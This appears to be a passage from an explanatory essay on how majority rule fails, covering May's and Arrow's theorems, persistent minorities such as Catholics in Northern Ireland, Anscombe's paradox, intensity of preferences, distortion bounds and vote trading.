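# How majority rule fails: oppressed minorities and shared voter error

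## What majority rule is and the two ways it can fail

Majority rule is a method for choosing between two options in which every vote counts equally and the option with more votes wins. Legislatures use it to pass most laws, panels of judges use it to decide appeals, and electorates use it in referendums. It is one of many aggregation rules, which are procedures for turning many people's preferences or judgements into one collective result.

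Critics have long made two complaints about majority rule. One is that a larger group can use its votes to override the basic interests of a smaller one, even when it understands what it is doing. The other is that when most voters share a mistake, majority rule turns the mistake into a decision, even if those voters mean no harm.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule is a theorem about votes between two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, Kenneth May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions. Each voter favours x, favours y or is indifferent, and the rule uses all the ballots to select x, y or a tie. Each example in the right-hand column breaks one condition and meets the other three. The examples come from Hansen's (2009) slides, which share the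 paper's title.

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every possible set of ballots leads to exactly one result (a tie counts as a result). | Majority rule, except that equal votes mean adopting both options |
| Anonymity | If voters trade ballots with one another, the result stays the same. | Majority rule, except that one voter's ballot counts twice |
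| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, the result switches too. | x wins only with more than two votes for every vote against it |
| Positive responsiveness | If an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins. | Unanimity, with a tie whenever anyone dissents (in a group of more than three) |

Anonymity and neutrality together require equal votes to produce a tie. Suppose four voters favour x and four favour y, and all eight switch sides. The totals have not changed, so by anonymity the result cannot change. But by neutrality, a win for either option would have to become a win for the other. Only a tie satisfies both conditions.

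*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches a proof that when votes are unequal, the option with more votes must win. For example, suppose x has five votes and y has three, but y wins or ties. By anonymity and neutrality, the side with three votes must then win or tie in every five-to-three split. Now suppose two of x's supporters switch to y. Since x now has three votes and y has five, x must win or tie. But y was already winning or tied and has gained two votes, so by positive responsiveness y must win outright. This is a contradiction, so x must have won the original vote. The same reasoning works for any margin.

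The theorem covers only two options. With three, majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle. If a third of the voters rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Anonymity and neutrality are the conditions that cause trouble for minorities, but theorists looking for weaker conditions have mostly tried to relax positive responsiveness instead. *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (Krukowski, 2023) remarks that anonymity and neutrality are usually considered very natural.

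Anonymity makes votes equal, so a bishop's ballot counts the same as a cleaner's. It also means that only the totals matter. If a town of 1,000 voters splits 600 to 400, the 400 may be scattered individuals who lost this time and will win next time, or they may be the town's entire religious minority, voting on whether the council should close their chapel. The result is the same either way. An anonymous rule can't give more say to people with more at stake, because that would require weighting their votes more heavily. Yet Christian List, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showing that when stakes differ, the rule that produces the most total welfare weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake.

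Neutrality means that neither option starts with an advantage. This seems right for a bus route, since the northern route has no claim to win when the southern one has more votes. Neutrality is harder to defend for the chapel, because 501 votes out of 1,000 are enough to close it, the same number needed to keep it open. A town could deliberately break neutrality by requiring a two-thirds majority for closure, much as a jury does when it presumes a defendant innocent.

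The theorem implies that any voting rule which sometimes stops a majority in a two-way contest violates at least one of May's conditions. That is a drawback only where the missing condition was worth having. May's proof that majority rule treats voters and options evenly doesn't settle whether a particular decision calls for even treatment.

### Preferences and judgements

May's conditions hold whether a vote expresses a preference (what the voter wants) or a judgement (what the voter believes to be true or best). Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), distinguish the two by what disagreement implies. If two friends vote for different restaurants because they like different food, neither has to think the other is mistaken. If two jurors disagree about whether the defendant fired the gun, each has to believe that one of them is wrong. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart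 Mill thought a political vote should always be a judgement about the public good, and compared it to a juryman's verdict.

The argument for majority rule depends on whether people are voting on preferences or judgements. For preferences, the Rae–Taylor theorem (also covered in List's encyclopedia entry) shows that majority rule gives each voter the highest expected gain if voters are equally likely to favour either option and all gain the same amount from getting their way. For judgements, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority is more reliable than any single voter if each voter is right more often than wrong and they err independently.

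Both depend heavily on their assumptions, which can fail. A persistent minority is a group that the same people outvote on most of what matters to it, so its members know in advance that they will be on the smaller side. The chapel-goers stand to lose far more than their neighbours stand to gain. Voters who all rely on the same bad newspaper do not err independently.

Real votes are seldom entirely of one kind. *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) gives the example of a ballot measure that would raise property taxes to pay for flood levees. A voter can consider how much tax they would pay and whether a flood would ever reach their home, but also whether the levees would make the community better off. These considerations may conflict, and the voter can only vote yes or no on the whole measure.

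In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff worked out a case in which this mixing produces an odd result, and Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells it. His percentages can be applied to the levee. Suppose 400 of 1,000 voters would gain from it and 600 would lose, and one in five voters in each group believes it serves the town as a whole. The 400 vote their interest, so all of them vote yes. The 600 vote their judgement, so 120 of them vote yes. The levee passes by 520 to 480, although it is in the interest of only 40% of voters and only 20% believe it is good for the town. The numbers are contrived, but the vote in this case reflects neither the majority's interest nor the majority's opinion.

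Kendall and Matsusaka also tried to estimate how much real voters mix the two motives. They fitted a statistical model to 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020. The model counts movement in the same direction by voters of different ideologies, beyond what their ideologies would predict, as a response to shared information about the common good. On this estimate, 74% of voters gave the common good substantial weight. Removing that motive would have changed the average voter's probability of supporting a measure as much as moving the voter 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican. The method depends on assumptions that nobody can test directly, chiefly that propositions near the ideological centre are more common than extreme ones. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but it seems safer to conclude that most voters have both motives.

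### Oppression and ordinary defeat

Oppression is serious harm to a group's basic interests or rights through a collective decision, such as a vote that takes away a religious group's only place of worship or tenants' right to vote. Every contested vote has losers, and a useful definition of oppression has to exclude most of them, such as cyclists who wanted a bike lane and got a car park.

Definitions differ most over whether oppression means violating a minority's rights or harming its interests. Thomas Jefferson's inaugural address of 1801, quoted in Annenberg Classroom's *Majority Rule and Minority Rights*, says that minorities have equal rights "which equal law must protect", and that to violate those rights "would be oppression". By this test, a small legal inequality counts as oppression, but a law that applies to everyone on paper and ruins one group in practice, such as a general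 ban on a garment that only one religion requires, may not. If the test is interests, the ban counts and the small inequality does not. The definition above covers either kind of harm, but only if it is serious, so some cases will be borderline. A special levy on one neighbourhood is an annoyance at ten dollars a year but a serious harm if it forces people to sell their homes.

Some writers also consider a majority tyrannical if it refuses to hear the minority or give reasons, or if it wins every time and never compromises. Both habits make oppression more likely, but neither is oppression in itself under the definition used here, since a group can lose repeatedly on matters that do it no serious harm.

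### Madison, Tocqueville and Mill

The classic warnings about majority tyranny come from three writers who each located the danger in a slightly different place.

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* (1787) to defend the proposed United States Constitution. He was worried about factions, groups of citizens united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. Minority factions worried him little because the majority can vote them down, but votes can't stop a faction that is itself the majority. Madison started from the maxim that nobody should be the judge in their own case. When a legislature makes law about private debts, creditors and debtors are both parties and judges, and the larger side can expect to win. He thought taxation offered the greatest temptation, because any excess tax the majority puts on the minority is money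 "saved to their own pockets". He did not expect morality or religion to restrain such a majority. He hoped that a large republic would have so many competing interests that a majority would rarely share an oppressive aim.

In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French visitor Alexis de Tocqueville asked to whom a wronged person in the United States could appeal. Public opinion was the majority's opinion, the legislature obeyed the majority, the executive was its instrument, juries were drawn from it, and in some states it elected the judges. Tocqueville argued that a majority with absolute power may abuse it, just as a single man may. He did not claim that such abuse was frequent in America, but he complained that the laws put no sure barrier in its way. He thought that customs and a weak central administration softened it. He attributed the majority's moral authority to two beliefs, that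 many people together are wiser than one and that the interests of the many should come before those of the few. These are looser versions of the two arguments in the jury theorem and the Rae–Taylor theorem.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill objected to the word "self-government". In practice, he wrote, it means the government of each person by all the rest, and the people "may desire to oppress a part of their number". He extended the charge from law to custom, arguing that social pressure leaves fewer means of escape than many kinds of political oppression. Such pressure needs no vote, so it falls outside the definition given earlier, though it can affect how people vote. Mill also acknowledged that this argument appealed to classes whose interests democracy threatened. An aristocracy that loses its exclusive privileges in a vote will call the result tyranny, but it usually doesn't meet the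 definition above.

### The two failures, apart and together

Mill came closest to describing the two failures together. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he divided the dangers of representative government into two kinds: ignorance and incapacity in the controlling body, and control by interests that differ from the general welfare. A chapter later, he described the form the second danger takes in a democracy as "class legislation on the part of the numerical majority".

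His category of ignorance is too broad, however. Ignorant voters' errors may largely cancel out if they point in all directions. The damage comes from systematic errors, which lean the same way across voters, and educated people can make those too.

The levee town can suffer either failure without the other. Suppose everyone wants to stay dry but trusts an official flood map that is wrong. They reject the levee by 900 votes to 100, and the river floods the whole town, but the majority has not oppressed the minority. Now suppose the map is accurate, and the 600 voters who live on the hill decide to send the floodwater through the valley, where the other 400 live. They have made no factual mistake, but they have seriously wronged the people in the valley.

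The two failures combine when a majority harms a minority because of a false belief about them. Suppose the hill votes to expel a religious group from the valley because most people wrongly think its members spread disease. The voters may be entirely sincere. Mill likewise thought the abhorrence that "made men burn magicians and heretics" was genuine.

Such combinations are unlikely to be pure coincidence, because people's interests affect what they are willing to believe. Madison thought that people's opinions and passions will influence each other as long as their reason is connected to their self-love. Mill argued that where one class is dominant, much of a country's morality comes from that class's interests and sense of superiority. His examples included planters and the people they enslaved. If the hill's residents also stand to get the valley's farmland, they have a motive to believe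 the rumour about disease. A legal right to stay would block the expulsion but wouldn't stop the rumour. A good medical study might end the rumour, but voters who mainly wanted the land could look for another excuse.

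## How one group comes to lose every vote

People usually accept losing a vote because they expect to win a later one, and the Rae–Taylor theorem expresses that expectation mathematically. But the theorem holds even when the same people lose every vote, so it can't show by itself that majority rule is fair to them.

### The Rae–Taylor theorem

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which voting rule a committee member should want before knowing what proposals will come up. The member is disappointed when a proposal they support fails or one they oppose passes. Rae concluded that majority rule makes these disappointments as rare as possible, and Taylor (1969) proved it mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

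Take a committee of five in which each member decides by an independent coin flip. A member who votes yes will win if at least two of the other four also vote yes. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and 11 of the 16 include two or more yes votes (six have exactly two, four have three, and one has four). The member's chance of winning is therefore 11/16, or 0.6875. The sum is the same for a member who votes no. Other rules do worse:

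| Rule for a committee of five | Average chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|
| Three votes pass a proposal (majority rule) | 0.6875 |
| Four votes pass a proposal | 0.625 |
| One member decides alone | 0.6 |
| Five votes pass a proposal (unanimity) | 0.531 |

On any set of ballots, majority rule satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can satisfy more people. It therefore satisfies at least as many people on average as any other rule, however likely each set of ballots is, so the argument doesn't depend on treating votes as coin flips. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) sets out this general version, which covers any pattern of preferences, including one in which the same people always vote together.

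Rae set aside differences in how much people care, but remarked that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) found that when some voters care more than others and their preferences are correlated, a different rule can give every voter better prospects than majority rule.

### Fixed blocs

Suppose a town has 100 voters in two blocs, one of 60 and one of 40, which disagree about everything. Under majority rule, the 40 lose every vote. The average chance of winning is 0.6, and majority rule still maximises it. If the town let the smaller bloc decide four votes in every ten, members of the larger bloc would win 60% of the time and members of the smaller one 40%. The average would fall to 0.52, so taking turns is worse by the theorem's standard.

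Each member of the coin-flipping committee has the average chance of winning, 0.6875, but no resident of the town has its average chance of 0.6. A person who didn't yet know which bloc they would belong to could treat 0.6 as their own chance, but a single draw would settle their results for life, and the actual residents already know which bloc they are in. The familiar argument that majority rule is fair because everyone wins some and loses some therefore depends on majorities that shift from one issue to the next.

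A weaker standard doesn't help the 40 either. Nakada and colleagues propose that, whatever the pattern of preferences, at least one voter should get their way more than half the time. If the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only anonymous rule that always meets this standard. If the larger bloc gains one person, making the number of voters odd, the town meets the standard because 61 people get their way all the time.

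Blocs can also form where there was no prior division. Rae noticed that three members of the coin-flipping committee could gain by holding a private vote first and then all voting for whatever most of the three preferred. Each would then get their way 12/16 of the time, up from 11/16. The two members left out would drop to one half, because the coalition's decision would not depend on what they want. The average across all five members would fall from 0.6875 to 0.65, because the three gain less in total than the other two lose.

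### Whether equal votes are enough

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) describe an extreme version of the two-bloc town. A jurisdiction has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, all with equal votes, and it regularly holds a referendum on white supremacy. Every white voter always votes for it, and every black voter always votes against it. The black voters clearly have a complaint, but it is hard to say whether it is about the voting or only about the policy.

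Some theorists, whom Su (2019) calls pure proceduralists in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, hold that fairness consists of equal votes under fair rules. On their view, a group that keeps losing under such rules is unfortunate but has suffered no inequality. This position relies on a distinction between power and luck, for which Ingham and Kolodny cite the political theorist Brian Barry. In the committee of five, for example, a member wins in 11 cases. Six of these show power, because the other four members split evenly and the member's vote decides the result. The other five show luck, because at least three colleagues already agree and the member would have won without voting. In the referendum, no single vote changes the result, so white voters have much better luck than black voters, but on this measure no individual has more power.

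But equal power may just mean that everyone is equally powerless. If a foreign governor made all the decisions, residents would have equal power, but the arrangement would hardly be fair. The legal scholar Lani Guinier, in Su's summary, argued that a fair democratic contest has to reward the winners while remaining acceptable to the losers. People can easily accept losing a contest they might have won, but a group that is certain to lose is like someone asked to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin. Guinier favoured having groups take turns, which in the two-bloc town would mean accepting the fall in the average from 0.6 to 0.52.

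The philosopher Thomas Christiano puts more weight on how permanent defeat affects people's standing. As Su explains the argument, members of a persistent minority can't correct the majority's biases or feel at home under its norms, so they can't see themselves as equal members of the community. Christiano concludes that they should get their way some minimum amount of the time. Su objects that there is no agreed measure of how bad the results must be before they outweigh a fair procedure. Su instead proposes requiring public justification, so that the majority has to answer the minority's arguments in the open. That might help if the majority is ignorant or mistaken, but it would do less for a minority whose opponents understand it and want something else.

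Permanent defeat also weakens a common reason for obeying laws one voted against, that one may be able to change them later. Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, considers groups whose interests consistently conflict with the majority's and who can't reasonably expect to persuade it. Greenaway argues that they have a duty to obey democratic laws only while the results meet a minimum standard of equality. This has the same difficulty as Christiano's proposal, because someone has to decide what the minimum is. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of democracy. If democracy is collective self-rule and one marginalised group always loses, only the majority is ruling itself.

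In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) argues that individuals have unequal power, a claim that none of the earlier arguments depends on. On this view, a person has more power when many others are disposed to act alongside them, even without controlling those others. Members of a persistent minority lack this "power of numbers", which members of a persistent majority have. Abizadeh concludes that political equality sometimes requires counter-majoritarian institutions such as federalism.

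Ingham and Kolodny reply that this argument rests on the wrong hypothetical. To measure a voter's power, we ask what would have happened if that voter had voted differently. If one white voter had opposed white supremacy, the other 2,000,000 would still have supported it, and the dissenter would have lost along with everyone else who opposed it. Abizadeh's conclusion follows only if whatever changed this voter's mind would also have changed the minds of the other white voters. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. By the same reasoning, he controls the weather, since if he had prayed on a dry day, he would have done so because rain was forecast, and then it probably would have rained.

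They also describe a committee of five in which a member of the minority has more power, by Abizadeh's measure, than a member of the majority. Two colleagues always oppose voter 1, and the other two vote together, siding with her less than half the time. If they side with her 30% of the time, she loses 70% of votes. The measure gives full credit for a vote that decides the result and partial credit for a surplus vote on the winning side. When voter 1 favours a proposal, a yes vote scores 0.30 on average from her and 0.225 from one of her permanent opponents. A no vote scores 0.72 from her and 0.525 from the opponent. The result is awkward for Abizadeh, but it also shows how little this kind of power may be worth, since most of the 0.72 comes from cases where voter 1 would vote against her own wishes and join a side that would win anyway.

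Theorists also disagree about which minorities should be compensated. Abizadeh wants to compensate groups marked out by a social position such as race, language or class, but not libertarians or Bolsheviks who keep losing because few people agree with them. Ingham and Kolodny argue that the power of numbers can't justify this distinction, because a Bolshevik may lose just as reliably as a member of a racial minority.

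Their objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim about individual power, but not the complaint itself. Ingham and Kolodny mention other grounds for it: black voters never get what they want, the resulting policies subordinate them, and as a group they have less power than white voters do.

These grounds are hard to separate in the referendum case, because white supremacy would be oppressive even if it passed only once. Su gives a milder example, adapted from earlier writers, in which most people care only about economic efficiency and a few would give up some of it for a cleaner environment. The few lose every time, though no single defeat ruins their lives. Their complaint is weaker than the black voters', and pure proceduralists would say they have none. But a neighbourhood that could do without any one improvement, such as a new park, a new clinic or a better road, can still suffer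 serious harm if it loses every such vote for thirty years.

### Northern Ireland, 1921–1972

Northern Ireland came close to the fixed-bloc model. From 1921 it had its own parliament within the United Kingdom, and the Ulster Unionist Party, whose supporters were overwhelmingly Protestant, formed every government until 1972. Catholics made up roughly a third of the population, and most of them wanted a united Ireland. Elections were regular, but the parties divided mainly over which state the territory should belong to, and few voters ever changed sides on that. A Catholic and a Protestant might agree about wages or rents and still vote for opposing parties because of the border.

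Some of the minority's defeats had causes other than majority rule. Catholics were the majority in the city of Londonderry, but the ward boundaries gave Unionists control of the council. Until reforms at the end of the 1960s, local elections also excluded many adults who didn't own or rent a home, while some businesses had extra votes. These rules violated anonymity. An honest count of equal votes would have helped Catholics in Londonderry, but it would not have given them a majority in the parliament. The British government suspended that parliament in 1972, amid serious violence. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 introduced a power-sharing system that, as Hobbs notes, aimed at greater political inclusion.

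### Coalitions that shift

Defenders of majority rule can reply that few majorities are as solid as the Unionist one. Most are alliances between people who want different things, and those left out can break up an alliance by offering some of its members a better deal.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, have to divide 90 units of money by majority vote. A and B can take 45 each and leave C with nothing. But C can then offer B 60 and keep 30, which B and C both prefer. A, who now has nothing, can offer C 50 and keep 40, which A and C both prefer. Then A and B would both do better by going back to 45 each.

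| Division | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the division above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 45 | 45 | 0 | |
| C outbids A | 0 | 60 | 30 | B and C |
| A outbids B | 40 | 0 | 50 | A and C |
| Original deal again | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |

This is a Condorcet cycle. No division is safe, not even 30 each, because somebody always has something that the other two could vote to take and share.

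Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, saw an advantage in cycles, which economists and political scientists often treat as a defect because they leave the result to depend on when the bargaining stops. Pluralists, who think that democracy works best with many overlapping groups, had identified the patterns of preference that keep a political system stable. Miller observed that these are essentially the patterns that social choice theory associates with unstable results. The same patterns can produce both unstable results and a stable system if losers stay loyal because today's result might not last.

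*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) also gives a short proof that a cycle and a permanent loser can't exist together. Suppose one voter loses every possible vote between two options. The majority's preferences must then be the reverse of that voter's ranking. That ranking runs from best to worst without a cycle, so its reverse can't contain a cycle either.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a committee can have neither cycles nor permanent losers. In Miller's example, three voters choose among four options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all three rank the fourth option, a compromise, second. The compromise beats every other option by two votes to one. Each voter loses when their favourite faces the compromise, but wins when the compromise faces anything else. Observers seldom find cycles in real committees and legislatures, but this doesn't mean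 that most votes there have permanent losers.

Shifting coalitions offer limited protection even where they exist. C can expect to rejoin a winning coalition eventually, but A and B may take everything in the meantime. That is tolerable for an annual budget, but not if A and B vote to expel C or take away C's vote, because then C can't make a counter-offer.

Fixed divisions are a more basic problem. Miller shows that if two unequal blocs rank all the options in opposite orders, every member of the larger bloc is a permanent winner, every member of the smaller one is a permanent loser, and cycles are impossible. In the town of 100, the 40 need at least 11 of the 60 to defect to win, but the 60 oppose every change the 40 want. The 40 also cannot trade their votes on other matters, because the 60 already have a majority and don't need them.

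Ethnic and religious divisions often have this effect even when the two groups want some of the same things. Suppose A and B belong to one community and C to another. C can still offer B 60 units, but B may refuse because accepting would look like betrayal, or because B's neighbours would punish it. Some questions also leave little room for an offer. The choice of which state a territory belongs to, for example, is much harder to split than money.

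Two communities can share a town without the smaller one losing every vote. If the town's 60 split 35 to 25 over a tax, the 40 can join the 25 and win by 65 to 35. The smaller community may even decide the outcome on taxes, schools and roads while losing every vote on religion. It becomes a persistent minority when the religious division also decides most other votes, as the division over the border often did in Northern Ireland.

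### Anscombe's paradox

The people who lose most often need not be a minority at all. In an effect known as Anscombe's paradox, after the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, most voters are on the losing side of most issues even though majority rule decides every one of them. Five voters and three issues are enough:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
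| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0 |
| 5 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Result | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | |

Voters 4 and 5 win on all three issues, while voters 1, 2 and 3, who make up 60% of the electorate, each lose on two. This is consistent with the Rae–Taylor theorem, which concerns the total number of wins and not how they are divided among voters. Three of the five voters win on each issue, which makes nine wins in total, six of them for voters 4 and 5. The average is therefore 0.6, as it was in the town with two fixed blocs, and no other rule could raise it.

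The paradox depends on fairly close votes. For more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all individual votes must be on losing sides. It therefore can't happen if the winning side averages 75% or more of the vote across all the issues.

Unlike the 40 in the town, voters 1, 2 and 3 could also do better by combining the issues into a single package. If all three issues matter equally to them, each would prefer yes on everything to no on everything, because they would then win on two issues and lose on one. The package would therefore beat no on everything by three to two. But no still has a majority on each issue taken separately, so voters could undo the package one issue at a time until they were back at no on everything. The package would then beat that outcome again, which makes this another Condorcet cycle. To keep their gains, each of the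 three would have to vote yes on the one issue where they would rather vote no.

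## When many weak preferences outvote a few strong ones

Suppose 100 people vote on a measure that would make 51 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 49 worse off by 10 units each. It passes by 51 to 49. The winners gain 51 units in total and the losers lose 490, so the group is worse off by 439. The Rae–Taylor theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about how many people get their way, not how much they care.

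An ordinary ballot records which option a voter prefers but not how much the outcome matters to that voter. The 51 would have cast the same ballots if they had stood to gain 100 each, and then the measure would have been well worth passing.

### The intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this difficulty in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) summarises his view that a minority that cares a great deal should be able to defeat a majority that hardly cares, but only if the minority's preferences really are that strong and the majority's that weak. Dahl doubted that any realistic rule could achieve this, partly because it is hard to observe how strongly people feel.

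Other theorists were less sure that intensity should count at all. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, reject the idea that a preference should win just because it is intense. They imagine two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to stay in and chat. Although it seems obvious that he should get his way, Kendall and Carey point out that Dahl gave no ethical reason for siding with people who feel strongly, only that doing so may keep a political system stable.

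One ethical reason to give strong preferences more weight is that doing so can increase total welfare. If playing bridge would ruin Mr Smith's evening and staying in would barely affect the others', then staying in does the most good. But this holds only if the strength of his preference reflects what he stands to lose, and not just his temper.

### External costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared voting rules by their costs. A person's external costs are those they expect to bear because of other people's decisions. These costs fall as more people are required to agree, and they disappear under unanimity, since anyone who would be harmed can refuse. But bargaining takes longer as more people have to agree, and under unanimity a single holdout can demand large concessions. Buchanan and Tullock recommended whichever rule minimises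 the sum of external and bargaining costs. By this standard, a bare majority has no special status, and a decision that could hurt people badly should require a larger one.

They illustrated external costs with farmers who vote on road repairs. To put numbers on it, suppose 100 farmers each use a separate road. Repairing a road costs $100 but is worth only $60 to the farmer who uses it, so nobody would pay for it alone. If 51 farmers vote to repair their own roads and split the $5,100 bill among all 100, each of them pays $51 for a repair worth $60. The other 49 each pay $51 and get nothing. The 51 gain $9 each, but the community loses $2,040. A majority with small gains can therefore outvote a minority with large losses, even when everyone has the same tastes, as long as the majority can split its bills among everyone.

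### Arrow's theorem

With more than two options, there is a further difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that when there are at least three options, no aggregation rule that turns voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: whatever rankings the voters submit, the rule produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
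- Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.

Pairwise majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce a Condorcet cycle. With only two options it meets all four conditions, so Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the loss of 439. But Arrow's framework also leaves out the intensity of preferences, because the voting rule uses only rankings and the independence condition rules out even indirect clues about intensity.

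The Borda count shows how ballots might give a clue to the strength of voters' preferences. With three options, each ballot gives two points to the voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last.

| 51 voters rank | 49 voters rank | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 151 | 149 | 0 | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 102 | 149 | 49 | B |

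In both rows, 51 voters prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A. In the second row, the 49 have moved A to last place, which suggests that they dislike it more, and B wins. The independence condition forbids this change of winner because nobody has switched sides between A and B. One argument for the condition is that the 49 could rank A last just to help B.

### Comparing one person's stake with another's

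The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters report numbers instead of rankings, if nobody may compare one person's numbers with another's. Many economists have held that such comparisons have no scientific basis. A person's choices can show that they care twice as much about a school as about a park, but they would make the same choices if both mattered ten times more to them. On this view, the figure of 439 is meaningless because it adds numbers measured in different people's units.

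Casella and Sanchez concede that the problem has no fully satisfactory answer. They quote Dahl's reply that we "must guess intelligently about such things". Guesses are often good enough. In the opening example, the measure does more harm than good unless we have exaggerated the losers' stakes relative to the winners' by a factor of more than 9.6. And if we refused to compare people at all, we couldn't say that losing a home is worse for one person than a slightly longer walk is for another.

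Another approach is to give each voter the same number of points, say 100, to divide among the issues on a ballot. The points are easy to add, but this method assumes that everyone has the same total stake in the results. Someone who would barely notice any of the results gets as many points as someone who could lose their home.

### How bad can a majority's choice be?

Distortion measures how much worse the option a rule picks from limited information can be than the best option. It is the worst-case ratio between the two options' welfare or cost, with the larger figure on top, so a distortion of 1 means the rule always picks an option as good as the best. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

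If stakes can be any size, majority rule's distortion has no upper limit. In the opening example, passing the measure is worth a total of 51 to its supporters and rejecting it is worth 490 to its opponents, a ratio of 9.6. If each opponent stood to lose 100, the ratio would be 96.

There is a limit to how badly majority rule can do if each voter's loss is their distance from the outcome. The distance might be physical, as when a town chooses a library site, or it might represent political disagreement. Let W be the winning option and L the losing one, with a distance D between them. Suppose w people vote for W and l for L.

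1. A voter's distances to W and L add up to at least D, because a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For someone who prefers W, L is at least as far away as W, so L is at least D/2 away.
2. The total cost of L is therefore at least w × D/2.
3. Choosing W instead of L doesn't raise the cost for anyone who prefers W. It raises the cost for each person who prefers L by at most D.
4. The total cost of W is therefore at most the total cost of L plus l × D.
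5. By step 2, D is at most twice the total cost of L divided by w. Substituting this into step 4 shows that W costs at most (1 + 2l/w) times as much as L.

Since W won, l is no larger than w, so the ratio is at most 3. A wider margin lowers this limit, to 2.33 for a 60–40 vote and 1.67 for a 75–25 vote.

The bound of 3 is tight. Suppose W and L are two miles apart, with 50 voters at L and 50 halfway between, slightly closer to W. If W wins the tie, the halfway voters travel about one mile each and the others travel two, for a total of about 150 miles. If L wins, the total is about 50. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) uses this arrangement to show that no rule can guarantee a better ratio unless it uses chance, because when the votes split evenly, the ballots don't show which group is halfway and which is right next to its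 favourite.

The opening example can also fit this model if the options are 10 apart, the 49 opponents are at L, and the 51 supporters are 4.5 from W and 5.5 from L. Each supporter still gains 1 if W wins, and each opponent still loses 10. The voters' distances to W total 719.5, and their distances to L total 280.5. The difference is still 439, but the ratio is only 2.57.

The ratio is smaller because the model doesn't allow for real apathy. The 51 are nearly indifferent only because both options are bad for them. A voter hardly affected by either outcome would have to be close to both options, which is impossible when the options are far apart. The guarantee is therefore more convincing for library sites than for a vote on closing a chapel that most voters never think about.

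The worst case may also be rare. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *Of the People*, studied elections in which both candidates are chosen at random from the voters. The average ratio is at most about 1.17 if everyone's position lies on a line, such as a left–right scale, and stays below 2 with more complicated patterns of disagreement. Pivato (2014) studied voting rules that always elect the option that beats each of the others by a majority, if there is one. Under these rules, a large electorate will very probably choose the option with the highest total welfare, provided people's utilities come from certain plausible random processes. These results are less reassuring when one side systematically has more at stake, as the chapel-goers do.

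Even a little information about intensity improves the guarantee. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, considered ballots that also record whether the voter's preferred option is at least 2.41 times closer than the other. This lowers the two-option bound from 3 to 1.83. Knowing each voter's exact ratio lowers it to 1.41, but no further, because the ratios don't show how one voter's distances compare with another's. But if voters may leave strong preferences unmarked, the best possible guarantee goes back to 3, as Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*.

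### Trading votes

Legislators have an old way of expressing intensity, which is to give up a vote on something they care little about in return for support on something they care about a lot. Suppose three of them vote on two measures:

| Legislator | Measure X | Measure Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

Without a trade, both measures fail by two votes to one, although each would raise total welfare by 3. If legislators 1 and 2 agree to support each other's measure, both pass. Each trader gains 4 and legislator 3 loses 2.

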